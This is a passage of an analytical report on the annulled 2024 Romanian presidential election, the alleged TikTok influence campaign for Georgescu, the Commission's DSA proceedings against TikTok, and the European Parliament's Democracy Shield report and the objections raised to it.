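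Particle News' *House Judiciary report says EU's DSA reaches beyond Europe* reports that the Commission denied interfering in national elections. It also summarises a fact-check by the French outlet TF1 Info, which found that the House report had confused the Commission's non-binding election guidelines with the binding rules of the Digital Services Act. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't fully answer the House report, which quotes a Meta record of a 2024 meeting where the Commission's head of DSA enforcement told platforms they could depart from the guidelines only if their alternatives were "equal or better". A company that heard this might reasonably have treated the guidelines as a minimum.

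### A campaign paid for by the Liberals

Another explanation is domestic. The House report cites articles by bne IntelliNews in December 2024 and the BBC in April 2025 on a finding by Romania's tax authority. According to the BBC, the authority found that the centre-right National Liberal Party had paid for the campaign. The BBC also reported that Romanian officials had still not provided concrete evidence of Russian interference.

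When the House report quotes the BBC, it inserts "alleged Russian" in brackets before "campaign". The BBC most likely meant the influencer campaign, because its article was about the TikTok influencers accused of triggering the scandal. The House report treats the finding as an explanation for the whole alleged Russian operation, but a payment to influencers would not account for the Telegram channels, the bought comments or the money that Bogdan Peșchir sent to Georgescu's promoters.

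The Liberals also had their own candidate, Nicolae Ciucă, and therefore no obvious reason to pay for Georgescu's publicity. The party may have bought a vague campaign for its own purposes, which Georgescu's supporters then took over by filling the comments with his name. That would fit VIGINUM's description of the method, but it would not explain who organised the takeover. Alternatively, someone in the party may have wanted to help Georgescu, perhaps to take votes from a rival. The tax finding, as reported, establishes who paid but not why. If it is correct, the influencers' money came from a Romanian party, which removes one of the main reasons for suspecting a foreign sponsor.

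### The criminal cases

The most serious case against Georgescu concerns events after the annulment. Prosecutors accuse him, the mercenary leader Horațiu Potra and 20 others of actions against the constitutional order. Potra's group allegedly planned to provoke violence and chaos by infiltrating the protests that followed the annulment (Mares, 2026, *Călin Georgescu va fi judecat pe fond*). On 6 August 2026, Romania's High Court cleared the case for trial (Dumitrescu, 2026, *Romania's High Court clears trial of far-right ex-candidate Georgescu*).

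The trial is under way at the Bucharest Court of Appeal. Stoian (2026), in *Călin Georgescu îl atacă pe Siegfried Mureșan*, reported a second hearing on 28 September, and another took place on 11 November. A conviction could show that Georgescu was involved in a plan for violence after he lost his place in the runoff, but it would not by itself show who had promoted him on TikTok before the first round.

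A separate fraud case has even less to do with the TikTok campaign. On 12 November 2026, prosecutors sent Georgescu and the businessman Ionel Rusen to trial for fraud. The prosecutors say the two men persuaded another Romanian businessman to pay €1.1 million for a supposed bank guarantee on a loan that never came through. Both men have been in custody since 29 September, according to Veridica's *Călin Georgescu, trimis în judecată în dosarul de înșelăciune*.

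### Whether the campaign changed the result

TikTok reported that the covert network devoted to Georgescu had only 1,781 followers, in a country where the company claimed more than 8.1 million users. But follower counts are a poor measure of the covert networks' reach, because their accounts mainly wrote comments under other people's videos. TikTok did not publish how many people saw those comments, or how often its recommender system then showed those people videos of Georgescu.

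The largest network is weak evidence that bought comments did not decide the election. It worked mainly for AUR, but the party's candidate, Simion, failed to reach the runoff. If bought comments were enough to win an election, he should have gained more from them than Georgescu did. The comparison is rough because Georgescu also had paid promoters and organised volunteers, and the network may have been aimed partly at the parliamentary election a week later.

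The rerun suggests that many voters wanted a nationalist candidate in any case. Georgescu could not stand in May 2025, and Simion, who campaigned almost entirely on social media, took about 40% in the first round, according to Radu in *Which urgent tech lessons must the EU take from Romania's election?*. Anger at the annulment probably won Simion some of those votes, so his result does not show how Georgescu would have done without the hidden campaign. Still, the result makes it unlikely that fake accounts created most of Georgescu's support.

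Monitoring groups have not filled this gap. Democracy Reporting International's *323 murky accounts and one denied candidacy* describes five weeks of monitoring before the rerun, during which the group identified 323 accounts that impersonated candidates or parties. The count measures how well TikTok enforced its rules, not what TikTok recommended to voters or whether the videos persuaded them.

Researchers typically audit a recommender system by creating test accounts, giving them different interests and recording which videos appear in their feeds. Had someone done this in Romania in November 2024, the results might have shown whether Georgescu's videos reached users who had shown no interest in him. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits were difficult to reproduce and that their findings held only for a short time. A new audit would test today's system,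 so the best remaining evidence of what Romanians saw is probably in TikTok's own records.

### The Commission's case against TikTok

The Commission can demand those records. It opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 17 December 2024, the same day that TikTok disclosed the first part of the largest covert network. According to Albert's *TikTok and the Romanian elections* (2024), the Commission is investigating whether TikTok diligently managed the risks to the Romanian election. It suspects failings in the recommender system, which coordinated accounts may have exploited, and in TikTok's policies on political advertising and paid political content.

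The EU's case against TikTok rests on the Digital Services Act, which concerns how platforms manage risks. TikTok could therefore have broken the law even if Russia was not involved and every organiser was Romanian. OCCRP's *EU to Investigate TikTok Over Romania's Cancelled Presidential Elections* (2024) instead describes the Act as a law that prohibits foreign influence operations. A finding against TikTok would not establish who organised the campaign or whether it changed the result.

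There is some independent evidence that TikTok enforced its rules poorly. The platform bans political advertising, yet Democracy Reporting International's *Skirting the Rules* found prohibited ads in Romania that had reached 300,000 users. The group also sent TikTok a list of 48 suspect accounts, and 42 were gone a day later. This suggests that TikTok's own checks had missed accounts it could recognise and remove quickly once outsiders reported them.

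If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. It had not reached a decision nearly 22 months after the case opened. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said on 8 October 2026 that the investigation was continuing and that officials were requesting considerable evidence from TikTok. They were also studying TikTok's behaviour in other European elections, according to Agerpres' *TikTok riscă amenzi de până la 6% din cifra de afaceri* (2026). Regnier said the Commission did not care who won elections, only that the result reflected the citizens' choice.

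Including other elections may strengthen the Commission's case about TikTok's general conduct, but it makes a quick answer about Romania less likely. Albert had already contrasted the slow analysis of systemic risks with the rushed, politically charged response to a crisis.

The European Commission has got further with other complaints against TikTok, but it began investigating those in February 2024, ten months before it opened the Romanian case. In May 2025 it preliminarily found that TikTok's advertising archive broke the law, partly because it did not show who had paid for ads. On 6 November 2026 it issued another preliminary finding, about the "For You" feed. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* says that the more users interact with one kind of content, the more of it they see, which can trap vulnerable people in streams of videos about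 sadness or body image. The feed's recommender system is also at the centre of the Romanian case, but this finding deals with mental health, not elections.

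## What the committee's report concluded and who opposed it

While the Commission was still collecting evidence from TikTok, the committee turned its witnesses' testimony into recommendations. The rapporteur, Tomas Tobé, first wrote a working document, dated 29 April 2025. He used the Romanian election to show how someone can exploit fake accounts, bots and selective amplification, and he singled out small influencers hired through sham marketing firms. His description is close to VIGINUM's account of the campaign. Tobé did not need to decide who was responsible, since the same methods would work for a foreign state, a party or a rich supporter.

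He also proposed a new European centre to combat FIMI, according to the European Parliament. Ursula von der Leyen announced the Commission's own plan for a centre less than five months later.

### From draft to resolution

Tobé's draft report is dated 18 December 2025, five weeks after the Commission presented its Shield, and became public on 21 January 2026. According to the EPP Group, he called the Shield "a welcome step" that did not yet match the scale of the threats. In the draft, he asked for stronger enforcement of existing digital rules and for reforms focused on "operational capacity, accountability, and preparedness", according to MLex's *Deeper reforms needed to safeguard EU democracy, draft report says* (2026). He also wanted the Centre to take operational responsibility for the relevant EU instruments.

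Members tabled 1,655 amendments, which the committee discussed on 17 March, according to the European Parliament's *Special Committee on the European Democracy Shield*. The fullest account of the changes is *The European Parliament’s Democracy Shield Report*, by the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), a civil society network. It explains that the draft had asked only civil society groups to be more open about their funding, and that members extended this to other kinds of lobbying. Members also called for basic operating grants for civil society groups and warned governments not to use transparency laws to restrict them. EPD's praise for the result is not neutral, because it had campaigned for amendments of this kind and groups like it would benefit from the grants.

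The draft had paid little attention to EU candidate countries, and members added them throughout the text. This change is more relevant to Romania because the influencers' script and the Sputnik-linked accounts both had connections in Moldova, a candidate country. Officials who watched only EU countries could have missed those connections.

The committee approved the amended report on 23 June by 20 votes to 9, with 2 abstentions. The full Parliament adopted it on 15 September by 420 votes to 220, with 26 abstentions, according to Mediafax's *Cum vrea UE să oprească un nou „caz Romania* (2026). The share in favour was similar in both votes, at about 65% in the committee and 63% in the full Parliament.

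### Russia, Romania and the annulment

Members named Russia as the primary external threat to European democracy and listed Belarus, China, Iran and North Korea as also active, according to the European Parliament's *Special committee adopts proposals to improve the European Democracy Shield* (2026). On the day of the committee vote, Tobé said, "The main threat to our democracy is Russia" (Magenta, 2026).

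This judgement concerns Europe as a whole and can be correct even if Russia had nothing to do with Georgescu's TikTok campaign. It adds no evidence on who paid the influencers or bought the comments. EPD's overview of the committee's text mentions no verdict on the annulment, which a parliamentary resolution could not have changed.

Mediafax wrote that the September vote turned experiences such as Romania's annulled election into arguments for stronger European defences. Those arguments are sound where they rest on the campaign's methods, which are fairly well documented, but weaker where they assume that a foreign state was behind it.

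### Fake accounts and recommender systems

The committee wanted platforms to react faster to electoral interference, especially when bots drive it, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs step up fight against foreign meddling with EU resilience centre plan* (2026). In Romania, TikTok removed the networks promoting Georgescu only after he had won the first round. If it had acted in the two weeks before the vote, it could have removed bought comments before more voters saw them. But TikTok believed that many of the people promoting Georgescu were real supporters, and faster action against bots would not have affected them.

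EPD reports that members also addressed how inauthentic activity can create an illusion of public support, which is how VIGINUM thought the Romanian campaign had worked. They asked for more openness about who is behind online content without ending anonymity, because activists and investigative journalists depend on it. In Romania, naming individual commenters would have revealed little, because a company selling fake engagement had posted many of the comments for an unknown client. Requiring such companies to identify their clients would have been more useful, and activists could have remained anonymous.

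The committee holds that the right to free speech belongs to people and does not protect machines, software or inauthentic activity. This principle is easy to apply to 27,217 invented commenters, but much harder to apply to a Georgescu supporter who downloads a clip from Telegram, alters it as instructed and posts it from his own account. He is a person expressing his opinion, but he is also part of a coordinated effort to manipulate TikTok's recommender system. People like him may have made up a large part of the Romanian campaign.

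Members warned that recommender systems designed to maximise engagement can amplify divisive or misleading content and so endanger elections. They proposed an option of non-personalised feeds, which would probably have made little difference in Romania. The DSA already requires very large platforms to offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling, and most people are unlikely to change the default. A non-personalised feed can also rank videos by popularity, in which case fake comments would still help a video rise.

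Members also worried that platform owners could manipulate their algorithms for political ends. Brussels Signal (2026) reported that Tobé supported fines for X and said its owner, Elon Musk, should not be able to use it to influence particular debates. In Georgescu's case, the documented weakness was that outsiders could exploit TikTok's system. Nobody has produced evidence that TikTok's owners or staff deliberately promoted him.

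### Influencers and hidden payments

The proposals on influencers fit the Romanian case best. According to EPD, members wanted influencers to follow a framework similar to journalistic standards and wanted to know who pays them, including through sponsorships and through the platforms. Journalists are normally expected to check who is behind a paid message. An influencer who did so in November 2024 would have found no trace online of the supposed clients, Progresia and Fundament.

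Disclosure alone might not have been enough. The unlabelled posts already broke the rules, and voters learn very little from a label that names an untraceable organisation. Someone would also have to verify the client's identity.

Members proposed that, at least once a year, platforms publish the payments they handle. Under an annual rule, TikTok might not have published Bogdan Peșchir's payments to Georgescu's promoters until well into 2025, months after the court annulled the election. To inform voters before they vote, the reports would have to appear within days during a campaign. They would also miss any money influencers received elsewhere, such as through FameUp.

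### Deepfakes, cyberattacks and sanctions

Members also called for action against malicious deepfakes and fraudulent advertisements, and for clearer distinctions between synthetic and authentic content. These measures may matter a great deal in later elections, but they would have had little effect on the TikTok campaign, because the videos VIGINUM described came mostly from real influencers and from supporters who altered ready-made clips.

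The committee also wanted the EU to classify electoral infrastructure as critical, as Bressanelli and Bernardi had recommended in their study for the committee. Mediafax's *UE își pregătește scutul pentru alegeri. Rusia, declarată principala amenințare* (2026) lists this among Parliament's demands in September. The proposal addresses a real problem, but the judges did not annul the election because of cyberattacks. Better protection would have removed one source of suspicion but would not have addressed the court's reasons for the annulment.

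The committee wanted to extend sanctions to those who enable Russian disinformation and to companies outside the EU, particularly Chinese ones, that help Russia evade existing sanctions. These wider sanctions would have been of even less use in the Romanian case, because the EU needs to know who organised the campaign before it can sanction anyone for it.

Members acknowledged that domestic and foreign manipulation are closely linked and that the EU cannot defeat one while ignoring the other. Romania's case supports this view. If the National Liberal Party did pay for the influencer campaign, a search only for foreign money would have missed it. This link also makes the report more controversial, because an EU body that studies domestic manipulation will eventually have to study national parties.

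### Enforcement of the Digital Services Act

Tobé said that the EU had digital laws such as the DSA but had not fully implemented them, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs do not want EU anti-disinformation body to be purely 'symbolic'* (2026). The Commission's unfinished case against TikTok supports his claim. In January 2026, two Romanian members of Parliament, Vlad Voiculescu and Dan Barna, called the Commission's response "unacceptably slow", according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026). The Commission answered that it was still collecting facts and data from everyone involved.

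Stronger enforcement would probably have helped more in Romania than anything else the committee asked for. The Commission can already demand TikTok's internal data without a new law, but members needed it to finish its work before the next election. A non-binding resolution can do little more than add political pressure.

### A permanent Centre for Democratic Resilience

The European Centre for Democratic Resilience began work on 24 February 2026, according to Mediafax, while members were still negotiating the amendments. EPD noted that many questions about the centre's structure and governance remained open.

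The committee wanted a binding legal act to establish the Centre, with its own budget and a role for every member state in running it. According to EPD, the Centre would be structurally autonomous so that it could outlast the present Commission. It would report regularly to Parliament, which would also have representatives in its governance. Without these safeguards, the Centre would depend on the present Commission's goodwill, and the next one could neglect or close it.

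Such a Centre might have helped Romania. The organisers had begun preparing months before the vote, so analysts who knew the method from other countries could have warned the Romanian authorities before the first round. TikTok would still have had to remove the accounts, Romanian officials to enforce the rules on campaign finance, and the court to decide how strong the evidence was.

The committee also raised the possibility of funding the Centre through a "polluter pays" principle. EPD describes this as a contribution from any organisation whose operations "negatively affect the information space". Charging companies that sell fake comments would be easy to defend, but a government could try to apply EPD's wording to a hostile newspaper or an opposition party. The Centre would also have a financial interest in finding polluters, since their contributions would fund it.

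### The case against the report

Before the committee vote, Tobé expected support from his own group, from Renew and from parts of the Socialists and Greens, and strong opposition from the far left and right-wing populists. The opponents who spoke most about Romania came from the right.

Beata Szydło, a former Polish prime minister, was the report's shadow rapporteur for the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR). She accepted that foreign interference, disinformation and hybrid threats were real, but objected in the ECR Group's *Szydło* that the Shield could come to give the Commission a supervisory role, a remedy that might become "more dangerous than the disease itself". She argued that elections and political debate must remain the responsibility of member states.

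In the plenary debate on 15 September, she asked members to remember what had happened in Romania after the first round, and said that attacks from outside must not be answered with interference from within. Fabrice Leggeri, a French member of the Patriots for Europe group, asked whether France or Poland would be next. Agerpres' *Anularea alegerilor în România și situația din Ceuta* (2026) reports both speeches and says that the debate's two main examples were Romania and Ceuta, a Spanish exclave in North Africa that had just seen an unprecedented influx of migrants. The Spanish Socialist Juan Fernando López Aguilar blamed state and non-state actors for spreading lies about the situation there on social media.

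Tobé answered the free-speech objection in his own speech, saying that neither foreign interference nor manipulation of the vote is freedom of expression. Supporters were harsher outside the chamber. Nathalie Loiseau, the committee's chair, said after the June vote that "a significant minority refuses to defend our democracies", and Tobé had warned that those who did not stop interference were "working for Russia".

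Szydło had agreed that the threats were real and disputed only who should deal with them, so none of this addresses her objection. The report offers a better reply, because members asked for an autonomous Centre that all member states help to govern, which is some protection against control by the Commission. The Centre would still move part of the work to the EU level, so she and the majority do disagree about where power should lie.

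Leggeri's warning is less convincing as an objection to this report, because none of the committee's main recommendations would give the EU a say in rulings on whether presidential elections are valid. Courts in France and Poland, like Romania's, already make those rulings under national law. The Romanian judges relied on intelligence notes whose underlying data the public could not check. There is still an indirect risk that judges in a future crisis could rely on a warning from the Centre in the same way, and they might give it extra weight because it came from the EU. The Centre could reduce that risk by publishing its evidence and stating clearly what it does not know about who was responsible.

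MCC Brussels, a conservative think tank with ties to Viktor Orbán's party in Hungary, makes a broader accusation in *The managed ballot*. The paper alleges that EU regulation, money, court rulings and pressure on reputations favoured certain election results in Romania, Poland and Czechia, and it treats Romania as the most serious case. It argues that these pressures reinforce one another without central coordination. That makes the theory difficult to test, since the absence of an order from Brussels would not count against it. As with the case against Russia, a general pattern of influence does not show who did what in Romania in November 2024.

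Csaba Dömötör, a Hungarian member, complained that the Shield did not address 164 candidates who, he said, could not stand for election after Hungary's new government changed the rules. Whether or not he was right about Hungary, he identified a real limit of the report. It is mainly about protecting elections from outsiders and online manipulation, and it offers much less to voters who believe their own authorities have treated a candidate unfairly, as many of Georgescu's supporters do.

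Several supporters criticised American companies in their speeches. Helmut Brandstätter of Renew said that US platforms aimed to spread hate, and Kim van Sparrentak of the Greens promised that Elon Musk, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin would no longer control European democracy. Neither point has much to do with Romania, where the disputed campaign ran mainly on TikTok, which belongs to the Chinese company ByteDance.

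News publishers also welcomed the report. News Media Europe's *News publishers react to European Parliament’s committee report* (2026) praises its calls for stronger enforcement, sustainable advertising models and greater prominence for trusted news sources. That prominence would benefit News Media Europe's members, and someone would have to decide which sources count as trusted. Many of Georgescu's voters in Romania were rejecting the political establishment, and an official list of trusted media might have confirmed their suspicions of it.

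López Aguilar told the plenary that the Commission must now be able to act so that the measures take effect. The Centre in particular needs a legal act, which the Commission would have to propose because Parliament cannot introduce EU legislation itself. Parliament and the national governments would then have to agree on the Centre's powers and budget.
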